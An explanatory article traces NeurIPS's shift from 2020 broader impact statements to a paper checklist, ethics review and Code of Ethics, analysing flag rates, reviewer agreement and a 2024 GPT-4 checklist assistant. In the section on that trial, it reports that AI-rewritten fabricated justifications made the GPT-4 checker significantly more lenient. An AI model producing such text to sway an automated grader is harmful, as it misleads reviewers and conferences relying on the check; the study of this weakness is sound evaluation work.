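# How NeurIPS moved from impact statements to a paper checklist, ethics review and a Code of Ethics

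## The 2020 impact statement and the first ethics reviews

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a yearly machine learning conference and one of the largest in the field. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, so the people who choose papers for NeurIPS have some influence over how the field presents its research. Since 2020 they have required authors to consider the harm their work might do. That year, every submission had to include a statement of its broader impact, and a small group of ethics reviewers examined a few papers that had raised concerns. A checklist replaced the statement in 2021, and the conference adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023.

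In 2020, according to NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), each technical reviewer judged the scientific merit of four to six submissions. An area chair oversaw about 20 submissions, led the reviewers' discussion of each one and wrote a summary explaining the decision to the authors. Senior area chairs, each responsible for about seven area chairs, kept those decisions consistent, and the four program chairs who ran the year's process made the final list of accepted papers. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs could see who had written a paper. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full submissions that year, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*.

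### What authors had to write

The program chairs set out the new rule in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020). Authors had to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to discuss negative outcomes as well as positive ones. The statement went before the references and did not count toward the eight-page limit.

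*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first posted in March 2018, had already proposed something very similar. It argued that computing papers habitually promoted their benefits to society and left out the harms, and that peer reviewers should require papers to discuss both.

NeurIPS gave authors little guidance on how to write the statement. Its FAQ (NeurIPS, 2020) recommended the Hecht paper, a blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one published paper as an example. It also supplied fill-in-the-blank sentences about the work's potential benefits, why it might have negative consequences, and the need for caution about what happens if the system fails. Authors could write that the discussion did not apply if their work was very theoretical or so general that they foresaw no particular application.

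According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), the conference's communications chair, Michael Littman, indicated in February 2020 that the statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, to protect authors' anonymity. But NeurIPS ultimately told authors to include the statement in the version that reviewers read.

### From a reviewer's flag to a decision

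NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked reviewers two separate questions about ethics. The first was whether the authors had adequately addressed the work's broader impact, with yes, no or only partially as the possible answers. The second, a yes-or-no question, was whether the research itself raised potential ethical concerns, such as data that reinforced unfair bias or an application whose primary purpose was harm or injury. Reviewers had to keep the second answer out of their overall score. The two answers could easily differ, since an author might write a thoughtful impact statement about a troubling dataset.

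A yes to the ethics question only flagged the paper. Specialists in ethics and machine learning could then review it further if the area chair shared the concern and the technical reviews were strong. The program chairs described this process in a summary that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on his blog, Computational Complexity. They had appointed an ethics advisor and invited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in areas including AI policy, fairness and transparency. Iason Gabriel, an AI ethics researcher, chaired the ethics review, which *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) later described as a pilot.

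Thirteen papers, or roughly one in 700 submissions, went to ethics review. According to the chairs, as quoted by Computational Complexity, NeurIPS rejected four of them for ethical reasons. The original technical reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs all took part in the assessment before a rejection. NeurIPS accepted seven papers conditionally, so the area chair would check the final version before the decision took effect. Some of these papers needed a thorough revision of the broader impact section, with a clearer discussion of risks and ways to reduce them. Others needed changes to the submission itself, such as the removal of problematic datasets. The chairs gave no outcome for the other two papers.

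The conditions could be hard to meet in time. NeurIPS planned to notify authors on September 25 and wanted final versions by October 22, which left about four weeks to remove a dataset and fix whatever depended on it.

Thirteen is also a poor estimate of how many submissions had ethical problems. Ethics reviewers did not see flagged papers with weak technical reviews, because the conference was likely to reject them anyway, and their authors could submit them elsewhere without hearing from a specialist. Ethics reviewers also did not see papers that no reviewer had flagged. The chairs called the exercise a success and praised the quality of the assessments, but they had designed the process themselves and were judging it on very few cases.

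### What NeurIPS could reject a paper for

NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020. In the call for papers, the program chairs warned that they might reject a submission for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", and they later reported four such rejections. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) incorrectly states that NeurIPS gained this power only in 2021.

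Liu and colleagues support their claim by citing the post in which Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced the 2021 checklist. The post allows the program chairs to reject papers on ethical grounds in extreme cases, but nothing in it suggests that their predecessors lacked this power. The mix-up may come from a narrower promise NeurIPS made to authors in 2020, that it would not reject a submission solely on the basis of the Broader Impact section. It could reject a paper for biased data or a harmful purpose. The statement still had some effect on decisions, since several of the seven conditional acceptances depended on a better one.

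NeurIPS went further than the 2018 proposal on rejecting papers. Hecht and colleagues had said that a conference should publish a paper even if its own authors and reviewers agreed it would do more harm than good. They wanted the pressure to come later, by making it hard for researchers who kept choosing antisocial projects to get a job, tenure or promotion, much as it is for plagiarists.

### Whether a conference should judge ethics

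Researchers were divided as soon as the rule appeared. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained to colleagues that it would trivialise important issues, and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors should publish statements about their own impact. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at New York University's AI Now Institute, took the opposite view. She told VentureBeat that companies put machine learning research on the market so quickly that authors ought to think beforehand about how others would use it. She said that leaving the matter to ethics specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher".

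The argument, by then about rejected papers, became much angrier in December 2020. Pedro Domingos, a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that it was alarming to see NeurIPS reject papers because of ethics reviews. He asked how anyone would guard against ideological bias in such reviews, and since when scientific conferences policed the ethics of technical papers. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that people like Domingos lacked the humility to admit that they had no skills in qualitative work. "Qualitative methods have rigor," she wrote, adding that ethical assessment could be generalisable and sustainable.

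GeekWire reported at the time that the exchange soon moved on to other quarrels, including an old one over the conference's name. Domingos's former department publicly criticised him. On the original question, its leaders argued that a line of research can still be valuable despite its potential for harm, but that nobody should be excused from considering that potential. This is a good argument for asking authors to write an impact statement, but it does not establish when a program chair should reject a paper.

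Domingos also made a weaker complaint in a 2020 opinion piece for The Spectator Australia, that a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on the social goods and evils of an obscure technical matter. Researchers whose work was that general could usually write "not applicable".

His question about bias is harder to dismiss. Chowdhury was right that people can make ethical judgements methodically, and other fields have long relied on them to do so, though with mixed results. Universities and hospitals use institutional review boards (IRBs) to approve research on human participants. An IRB has the fairly narrow job of assessing what a study may do to its participants. Yet *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which different boards reached widely varying decisions. Researchers and board members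 nevertheless tend to regard IRBs as useful and necessary. The NeurIPS ethics reviewers had a much broader remit and no precedents, so there is little reason to think they would have agreed more often. Such variation is consistent with ideological bias but does not prove it.

Fortnow raised the problem without the hostility. He wrote in Computational Complexity that he could not say what criteria had led to the four rejections because he could not see the process. He allowed that the authors might have violated professional ethics or inadvertently built on biased data, and that these could be legitimate reasons. But he saw a fine line between that and rejecting papers because reviewers disliked the results or the questions.

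In 2020, the only public criteria for ethics review were in one sentence of the call for papers, which mentioned unfair bias and harm or injury. NeurIPS had shared guidelines with its ethics reviewers but not with authors. It committed to publishing reviews only for accepted papers, which excluded the four rejections. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) later acknowledged in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that no public guidelines had existed, and offered the new document as the remedy.

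### The challenges Prunkl and colleagues listed

Hidden criteria were one of several problems. Prunkl and colleagues compared the requirement with older forms of oversight and noted that it came late. An IRB or a funding body can examine a project before it begins, but NeurIPS authors write their statement after the research is finished, when it is easier to describe a risk than to remove it by changing the project.

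Predicting the effects of research is also difficult, partly because one machine learning technique may have a vast range of uses. Even social scientists who specialise in forecasting the effects of technology struggle with it, and most computer scientists have no training in it. Prunkl and colleagues cite an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list any environmental, health or societal risks of their projects. Very few addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future societal ones. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, the applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who engaged more extensively with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

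NeurIPS had no established best practice to offer authors writing impact statements or reviewers judging them. SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, had faced a similar problem in 2015, when its program committee considered a study of internet censorship that had gathered data through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. The field had not yet agreed on a norm for the committee to enforce, so after long debates the committee published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy.

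The organisers never said precisely what the statements were for. They might have wanted to raise awareness, anticipate harms, catch unethical research, or some mixture of these. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, also found the intended outcomes ambiguous. Without a stated aim, it is hard to tell whether the requirement worked. Authors also could not see how a reviewer's verdict on their statement affected the ethics review or the final decision, and Prunkl and colleagues warned that a process researchers suspect of political bias will meet growing resistance.

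The remaining challenges concern authors' motives. A good statement takes time, and researchers facing a conference deadline will usually spend that time on the paper, especially when the statement hardly affects their chances of acceptance. The promise not to reject a paper over its impact section made this worse. Employers, particularly companies, may prefer that their staff play down certain risks. Authors may also do so unprompted, because people tend to reason toward conclusions that suit them.

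Hecht and colleagues foresaw in 2018 that some authors would respond with boilerplate, but thought even boilerplate would be an improvement, because papers almost never mentioned harm. Prunkl and colleagues were less sure, arguing that a shallow statement can give readers a false sense of security and lead authors to treat ethics as a box to tick once the research is done.

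## The paper checklist that replaced the statement

The four program chairs for 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues, dropped the impact statement after one year. They had read authors' answers to a survey on the 2020 conference, listened to a workshop about the statements, and consulted researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. Both requests were reasonable, since the 2020 statement came with little instruction and had a fixed place in the paper.

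The chairs replaced the impact statement with a list of questions about reproducibility, limitations, research ethics and societal impact. They drew on the reproducibility checklist NeurIPS had used since 2019, other conferences' ethics questions and existing templates for documenting datasets and models. Volunteers tried the new list on their own papers before the chairs released it.

### How the checklist works

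Every full submission had to include the checklist. The chairs put it in the conference's LaTeX template, in which authors write their papers, so that authors would notice the questions early. Authors answered each question with yes, no or n/a, and could add a short justification or point to the relevant part of the paper. The completed checklist appeared after the references, where reviewers could consult it.

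NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) had 18 questions. Many applied only to papers with proofs, experiments, datasets or human participants, but everyone had to answer "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" and "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors also had to state whether they had read the ethics review guidelines and ensured that their paper conformed to them.

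Answering no to a checklist question was not in itself a ground for rejection. Beygelzimer and colleagues generally preferred a yes but accepted that a no was sometimes fine, and they planned to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms. This makes sense for limitations, because authors who expect a penalty for admitting a weakness will hide it. But accepting a no also meant that authors could meet the societal impact requirement by truthfully reporting that they had not discussed it.

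The chairs also began counting the discussion of impact toward the page limit, which had not applied to the 2020 statement. They raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give societal impacts priority in the extra space. But Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *AI Ethics Statements* that authors could use the page for something else. Adding another experiment would usually improve a paper's chances of acceptance more than discussing its impact.

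### What authors wrote in 2020 and 2021

Most papers accepted in 2021 seem to have included no discussion of societal impact. Liu and colleagues searched the final versions of the papers, along with any PDF appendices, for five phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact". They found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. Of those, 28.9% had one in the appendix, where the page limit didn't apply.

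A keyword search can miss a discussion that uses different words. Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion in any of them, but that is a small sample. If the search had missed a discussion in one of every five of those papers, a dozen could still have included none of them. The true share would then be about 46%, which is still less than half.

Liu and colleagues did not count the checklist answers, so their figures do not show how many authors who included no discussion had answered no and how many had decided that the question did not apply. They also had no data on discussions in rejected papers, which made up most submissions.

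In 2020, by contrast, all accepted papers had a statement of some kind. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 and judged that 185, about 10%, were effectively opt-outs, some consisting only of the words "Not applicable". The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers. The overall figure probably understates how many authors avoided the task, because the researchers counted every statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt.

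The discussions also became shorter. Liu and colleagues found a median length of 113 words in the main text in 2021, down from 136 for the 2020 statements (Ashurst and colleagues give 138 for 2020). The real fall was much larger, because the 2020 figure includes statements in which authors opted out in a few words, while the 2021 figure excludes the two-thirds of papers with no discussion.

Many of the 2020 statements were perfunctory, though. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors reported spending less than two hours on their statement, and just under half less than one. Statements also leaned positive by what Ashurst and colleagues call a crude measure, with synonyms for "positive" appearing an average of 4.6 times in each and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Some authors discussed only effects on their own technical field, and others considered only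 the next few months. A few took the task very seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 discussions from 2021 in detail. NeurIPS had asked only about negative impacts, but authors discussed positive ones in 36% of the sample, usually alongside the negative. In 18%, they warned against using a method outside the setting they had designed it for. In 14%, they attributed possible harm to malicious users, who might produce deepfakes or conduct surveillance. In 7.8%, they wrote that theoretical work had no societal impact.

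Only 11% of papers proposed a way to reduce a harm, and just five papers, or 2.2%, put one into practice. One of the five addressed the environmental impact of training large models by using an approximation that needed much less computation. Some of the proposals had little substance. One paper warned that its algorithm could help someone identify minorities and discriminate against them, then added only that people should make sure this did not happen.

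Liu and colleagues see a pattern of researchers disclaiming responsibility and worry that writing such disclaimers may strengthen authors' belief that the consequences are beyond their control. This is plausible, but they studied texts and did not ask authors what they believed. Blaming a malicious user is also sometimes accurate. One of their examples is a method for finding flaws in neural networks, which can help engineers fix the flaws or help an attacker exploit them. Its inventors may have little control over which happens. Liu and colleagues' more useful criticism is that authors who think only about malicious users will overlook the harm that well-meaning users can do.

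### Comparing the two formats

A compulsory section makes authors consider a question many would otherwise skip. In 2020, three-quarters of authors in the theory category wrote something even though they could have opted out. A separate section is also easy to find, for readers and for people studying how the field thinks about harm. But NeurIPS required only that the section exist. With no standard of quality and little reward for effort, most authors wrote a short paragraph.

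The checklist saves time for authors with nothing useful to say and spares readers some filler. But there is little sign that the discussions that remained in 2021 were better on average, as they should have been if the only effect had been that the least interested authors dropped out. The discussions were shorter, and very few contained a practical response to the harms they described.

This comparison is limited because nobody has assessed the statements from both years using the same criteria, and NeurIPS changed several things at once. The number of discussions may have fallen as much because of the page limit as because of the checklist. The conference could have introduced the checklist and still let authors discuss impact outside the page limit. On the available evidence, the compulsory section led many more authors to write about societal impact, but neither format led many of them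 to do anything about it.

With either format, reflection comes too late if it begins when authors are preparing a submission. Liu and colleagues urge researchers to start while they can still change the research question. The 2021 chairs hoped that putting the questions in the template would encourage earlier thought. It probably helps a little, but most researchers open the template when they are ready to write. Liu and colleagues also suggest using past impact statements to choose new projects, since these often describe ethical problems that a whole subfield has left for future work. NeurIPS cannot require any of this, because it first sees a project when the authors submit the paper.

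### Later versions and other conferences

NeurIPS has kept the checklist but changed how authors submit it. In 2023, authors entered their answers in OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses to manage submissions. In 2024, NeurIPS moved the checklist back into the paper's PDF.

In the 2024 template, NeurIPS (2024) also warned that it would desk reject any paper without the checklist, which means rejecting it without a full review. The 2023 call for papers had already required a checklist and allowed rejection for failing to meet the submission requirements, but it had not said explicitly that a missing checklist would lead to desk rejection. The 2024 template also required a justification of one or two sentences after every answer, even n/a. NeurIPS now required authors to publish the checklist with the final version of an accepted paper, which the chairs had only encouraged in 2021.

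By 2024 NeurIPS had also changed its question about societal impact to ask whether the paper discussed "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts", as it had wanted papers to do in 2020. Authors can still leave the subject out of the paper, but those who answer no or n/a are now supposed to explain publicly why their work has no societal impact or why the paper does not address it.

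NeurIPS has not applied the new wording consistently. In April 2026, its online guide to the checklist did not match the template. The guide still asked authors only about negative impacts, and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", and it described the justifications as optional.

Both documents advise authors to mention a harmful use if there is a direct path to it from their work. Someone who improves a model that generates images might mention deepfakes, but the inventor of a general algorithm for optimising neural networks does not need to add that it could help people train deepfake models faster. This rule prevents a lot of pointless speculation. It also excuses researchers from discussing the effects of advances that make every kind of AI system more capable, which may be the largest effects.

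By 2024 NeurIPS had added a question on safeguards, which had no equivalent in 2021. Authors who release data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators or datasets collected from the web, must state whether the paper describes safeguards for responsible release. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. It acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult and asks authors to make a good-faith effort. The question is an improvement because it asks about precautions authors have taken, which Liu and colleagues had found hardly any of in the 2021 papers.

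The penalties for a bad answer are still uneven. NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will think poorly of a "no" on whether the paper's main claims match its results or whether other researchers could reproduce its experiments, but it gives no such warning for the questions on societal impact or safeguards.

The 2026 checklist template had 16 questions, including one on whether authors had described any important or unusual use of large language models in their methods (NeurIPS, 2026). In its 2026 main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) told authors that they did not need a section titled "broader impacts" and kept the 2021 rule that any discussion of negative impacts had to fit within the page limit.

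Other conferences have adopted the idea. ICML (2024), another large machine learning conference, based its paper guidelines on the 2022 version of the NeurIPS checklist. The *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is "largely based" on the 2021 version. It is used by ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for several natural language processing conferences. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that accepted papers would include their completed checklists as appendices, starting with that year's EMNLP conference. It can desk reject a paper if the authors fill out the checklist incorrectly or misleadingly. This is stricter than rejecting only papers that omit the checklist, but enforcing it requires comparing the answers with the paper.

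### The 2024 trial of an automated checker

NeurIPS tested whether a language model could compare authors' checklist answers with their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that authors could choose to use before submitting to the 2024 conference. For each of the 15 checklist questions, the tool gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the paper and the author's answer and justification. GPT-4 then wrote comments and a score, shown as green for no significant concerns or orange for needs improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

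Authors made 234 submissions to the tool, covering 184 different papers. Every submission received at least eight orange ratings, and more than half received 12 or 13. Of 63 participants surveyed after using the tool, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. The share who found it useful was about 20 percentage points lower than the share who had expected to. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. One author reported that GPT-4's feedback treated a thought experiment as a real one and included a request for details of the setup.

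The users were volunteers, and most did not answer the second survey, so the approval rate may be too high. The evidence that authors acted on the comments is better. Authors ran 40 papers through the tool twice, and in 39 of them they had rewritten at least one justification, often more than doubling its length. Three authors changed their answer on societal impact from n/a to yes. But a longer justification does not necessarily mean a better paper, and there was no comparison group to show what authors would have changed without the tool.

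The checker was least dependable on the question about the conference's Code of Ethics. When Goldberg and colleagues ran the same paper through it several times, scores on the other 14 questions varied less than they did between different papers, but scores on the ethics question did not. A score on that question therefore gave an author little information about the paper.

Goldberg and colleagues also tried to fool the tool by using AI to rewrite authors' justifications, and found that fabricated justifications could make GPT-4 significantly more lenient. This weakness mattered little in the trial, because an honest author has no reason to exploit it when the results are private, but it would matter a great deal if a conference used such a tool to decide which papers to reject.

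Later models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest. NeurIPS does not appear to have offered the checklist assistant again. For 2026, it listed an experiment in AI reviewing on its website instead.

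## Ethics review in practice: which papers are flagged and what happens to them

Authors fill out the checklist about their own work. Ethics review adds an outside opinion, but only on papers that someone has flagged. In 2021 NeurIPS turned the previous year's small pilot into a regular part of reviewing and recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning.

### The route of a flagged paper

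A technical reviewer who suspected an ethical problem could tick a box on the review form and choose the relevant areas from a list of seven that included privacy, legal compliance and harmful applications. Area chairs could also flag a paper. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%, according to Bengio and colleagues, who ran the process.

An algorithm assigned each flagged paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise, giving each reviewer four or five papers on average. The reviewers' expertise did not match demand very well. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 knew about bias and fairness, which came up in 34 papers, but only 13 knew about legal compliance, which came up in 28. Two ethics reviews were completed for 202 papers, one for 48 and none for about 15.

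Ethics reviewers could start only once the technical reviews were in, so they worked while authors were writing their first responses. Authors could see then that their paper was flagged, but the ethics reviews arrived later, during the discussion that followed. Ethics reviewers joined that discussion like any other member of the paper's committee. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, or 31%. The area chair considered both the technical and ethics reviews, and the most serious cases went to the ethics review chairs and program chairs for a final decision.

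Ethics reviewers had little time. They did not have to read whole papers, and the checklist pointed them to the relevant passages. But Bengio and colleagues found that these pointers were not enough and that, without reading the whole paper, reviewers struggled to judge whether its authors had thought about a problem. The schedule had improved by 2024, when Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), who chaired that year's ethics review, set aside ten days in July for main-track papers, before authors responded to their reviews in August.

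In 2020, ethics reviewers saw only papers with strong technical reviews. The 2021 chairs sent them every flagged paper, including those unlikely to be accepted, because they wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive". They thought all authors could use the feedback to improve later versions of their work. This was sensible, but it required a much larger pool of ethics reviewers, who spent most of their effort on papers that NeurIPS did not accept.

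### Few papers failed on ethical grounds

NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight main-track papers in 2021, requiring changes that the ethics reviewers had helped to choose. All eight were eventually accepted. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds because they thought the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due, though a journal could have given them another six months.

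The new Datasets and Benchmarks track, for papers about datasets and evaluation methods, had its own review process. The organisers initially left it out of ethics review, then added it after reviewing had begun. Ten of its papers were then flagged, and NeurIPS rejected one of them partly for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues recommended including the track from the start in future, since many ethical problems concern data.

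NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% overall. The acceptance gap among reviewed papers is wider, because the overall rate includes papers that dropped out before review and could not have been flagged.

Officially, ethics explains very little of this gap. At the overall acceptance rate, NeurIPS would have accepted about 68 of the 265 flagged papers instead of about 42, but the chairs attributed only one rejection to ethics. A more likely explanation is that reviewers flag weak papers more often. Bengio and colleagues report that some reviewers flagged papers they didn't like, for example because the results were poorly presented. Technical reviewers had also submitted their initial scores before the ethics reviewers started. Still, the published figures cannot rule out that some reviewers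 scored a paper lower because they were worried about its ethics, or that an area chair let an ethics review tip a close decision.

### What ethics reviewers asked for

The problems Bengio and colleagues saw most often included giving little thought to technology with obvious potential for abuse, such as systems that generate realistic faces or imitate voices, and describing an attack on a publicly deployed system without properly warning the organisation that ran it. Others were collecting personal information with no concern for consent, not explaining where data came from, and apparently mistreating the online workers who labelled it. Some projects clearly involved human participants but had not gone through an IRB.

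Authors also kept using deprecated datasets, which their creators have withdrawn or advised against using, often for ethical reasons. One example is 80 Million Tiny Images, a 2008 collection of small photographs. Liu and colleagues describe a 2021 paper that used it. An ethics reviewer recommended removing the dataset, and the authors agreed to substitute another. They explained that they had used it "simply because" a paper published at another conference earlier that year had done so.

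Ethics review worked about as well as it can in this case. The reviewer knew something the authors apparently did not, and the remedy was clear and feasible. The exchange also shows how a withdrawn dataset stays in use. Each new group of researchers chooses the same data as earlier papers so that it can compare results.

Liu and colleagues found this example by reading all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. In 51% of the reviews, the reviewer asked authors to identify or discuss an ethical issue, and in 27.1%, to take steps to reduce the harm. Liu and colleagues also classified the recommendations by how they would change the paper. Reviewers wanted material added in 66.7% of the reviews and removed in only six (6.3%). One of those six reviewers suggested dropping experiments that predicted whether people were attractive.

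Ethics reviewers usually asked for more text. Even when they recommended reducing harm, some asked only for a fuller discussion of how to do it. One reviewer told authors that they did not have to fix the two problems raised in the review, but should explain how those problems affected the value of their model. Such requests are understandable because the text is the easiest thing to change at that stage, but they meant that ethics review mostly produced more of the kind of discussion found in the old impact statements.

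Reviewers also differed over how much to blame authors for problems they had inherited. In 14.6% of the reviews, the reviewer described an issue as part of a larger problem in the field. Some used this as a reason to let the paper through. One wrote that two very large image datasets, JFT-300M and JFT-3B, were reasonably established and that a single set of authors should not have to answer for their use. Others thought that authors still had to deal with the wider problem, especially when their own work used sensitive data such as health records. Both positions are defensible, but a conference that leaves the choice to individual reviewers will treat similar papers differently. Deprecated datasets are easier to handle because reviewers can point to a withdrawal notice.

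Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews (58%), and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. This is encouraging, but it probably overstates how receptive authors were overall. The sample included every accepted paper that had gone through ethics review, but only a few rejected papers, whose authors had chosen to make their reviews public. Reviews of the other 215 rejected papers were not public. The reply rate for all ethics reviews that year was 31%, so the authors in the sample were unusually engaged. They also had good reason to be agreeable while NeurIPS was still deciding on their papers.

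Authors may also promise a change in a reply without making it in the paper. Liu and colleagues note that NeurIPS verified changes before acceptance only for conditionally accepted papers. For most accepted papers with flags, no one was required to check whether the promised changes had been made.

### Whether reviewers agreed

Whether a paper was flagged depended largely on which committee reviewed it. In 2021 NeurIPS ran an experiment in which two independent committees reviewed each of 882 submissions. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

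If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have had about 0.6 papers in common (23 × 22 ÷ 882) rather than three, so the flags did carry some information. But of the 42 papers flagged by at least one committee, 39 would have escaped ethics review if they had gone only to the other committee. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), which reports the full experiment, attributes the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. Some of it is ordinary noise in peer review, since the two committees also disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the papers. Reviewers on the same committee rarely agreed about flags either. Across all submissions, only eight papers received a flag from more than one reviewer.

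Ethics reviewers agreed with each other considerably more often. Among papers with two ethics reviews, 61% had at least one reviewer who saw no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other reviewer did see one. This gives three groups:

| Verdict of the two ethics reviewers | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Both saw an issue | about 39% |
| Neither saw an issue | about 35% |
| They disagreed | about 26% |

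The two reviewers therefore agreed on about 74% of papers. Each saw an issue roughly half the time, so chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement. The agreement is moderate, and the reviewers may have influenced each other because they took part in the same discussion, but it is still reasonable evidence that the specialists were responding to something in the papers. An author whose paper they disagreed on could fairly complain that another pair might have reached a different verdict.

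About 35% of the flagged papers clearly did not belong in ethics review. Bengio and colleagues put the figure at 61%, which is too high because it includes the disputed papers. The form was partly to blame, because it wrongly gave plagiarism as an example of an ethical issue. Reviewers flagged 47 papers for research integrity, the area that included plagiarism. Plagiarism cases should have gone to the program chairs as possible violations of the Code of Conduct, the conference's separate rules on professional behaviour.

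The figures on whether authors had acknowledged a problem are less reliable. In 82% of papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer indicated that the authors had not acknowledged the issue, yet in about 35% neither reviewer thought there was an issue. These shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% of the papers must fall into both groups. Some reviewers presumably ticked the box to mean that there was nothing to acknowledge.

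### The papers nobody flagged

Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of common deprecated datasets and for work on surveillance or the generation of faces and voices. They found papers that should have had an ethics review but had not been flagged. Bengio and colleagues do not say how many they found, and they could not estimate how many others they had missed.

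A keyword search works well for finding papers that use deprecated datasets, because datasets have names and authors normally state which one they used. It also works for topics such as facial recognition. It is much worse at finding studies that collected data without consent, because authors who did not think about consent will not have used the word.

The 2021 chairs recommended running such searches early and automatically, and training technical reviewers to recognise which papers to flag. The 2022 chairs searched for keywords again and published a list of deprecated datasets so that authors and reviewers could check a dataset's status.

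### The counts since 2021

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 419 main-track papers and 81 papers in the Datasets and Benchmarks track were flagged. Of the 328 people invited to review them, 128 agreed. Technical reviewers had not selected any area of concern for 115 of the main-track papers, and the form did not let them explain their concerns in their own words. Someone had to go through all 115 by hand to work out what the concern might have been, and 103 had no apparent ethical issue.

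The datasets papers had more substantial problems. Of the 81 flagged, 31 had confirmed ethical issues, including problems with consent, privacy and data copied from websites. The chairs classed two as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track's own chairs made the final decisions. Luccioni and colleagues do not report those decisions or any outcomes for the main track.

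A year later, NeurIPS (2023) published different counts for 2022, with 362 flagged papers in the main track and 112 in the datasets track. The new total was 474 rather than 500, but the datasets figure was more than a third higher. The later report labels its statistics preliminary and does not explain the change.

| Year and track | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share flagged | Published outcomes |
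|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 main | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 8 conditional acceptances, 1 rejection |
| 2021 datasets | not given | 10 | not given | 1 rejection, partly for ethics |
| 2022 main | 10,411 | 419, later 362 | 4.0%, later 3.5% | none |
| 2022 datasets | 447 | 81, later 112 | 18.1%, later 25.1% | 31 confirmed issues, 4 of them severe |
| 2023 main | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% | none |
| 2023 datasets | 976 | 107 | 11.0% | none |
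| 2024 both tracks | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | none |

The table leaves out 2020, because that year's narrower selection makes its count not comparable.

The 2023 ethics review chairs were encouraged that the share of datasets papers with flags had dropped, and took this as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously, but flag rates are weak evidence of that. Reviewers in 2021 had barely agreed on which papers to flag, and the size of the drop depends on which 2022 count is right. The same reasoning would also imply that researchers took ethics much less seriously in 2024, when NeurIPS (2024) reported that the overall rate had risen from 3.8% to 5.5%. Changes in the instructions, the mix of topics or reviewers' habits could explain either the drop or the rise.

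The percentages in the 2023 breakdown by issue are also wrong, because they divide by 362, the previous year's total, instead of the 395 main-track papers flagged in 2023. Reviewers flagged 122 papers for discrimination, bias or fairness, which is 30.9% of flagged papers, not the reported 33.7%. The chairs describe this as nearly triple the 2022 rate of 13.0%, but it is about 2.4 times that rate. Part of the increase comes from a change to the form. In 2022, 80 flagged papers had no area selected and 38 were marked "I don't know". In 2023 reviewers had to choose at least one specific area, so the numbers for most areas were bound to rise.

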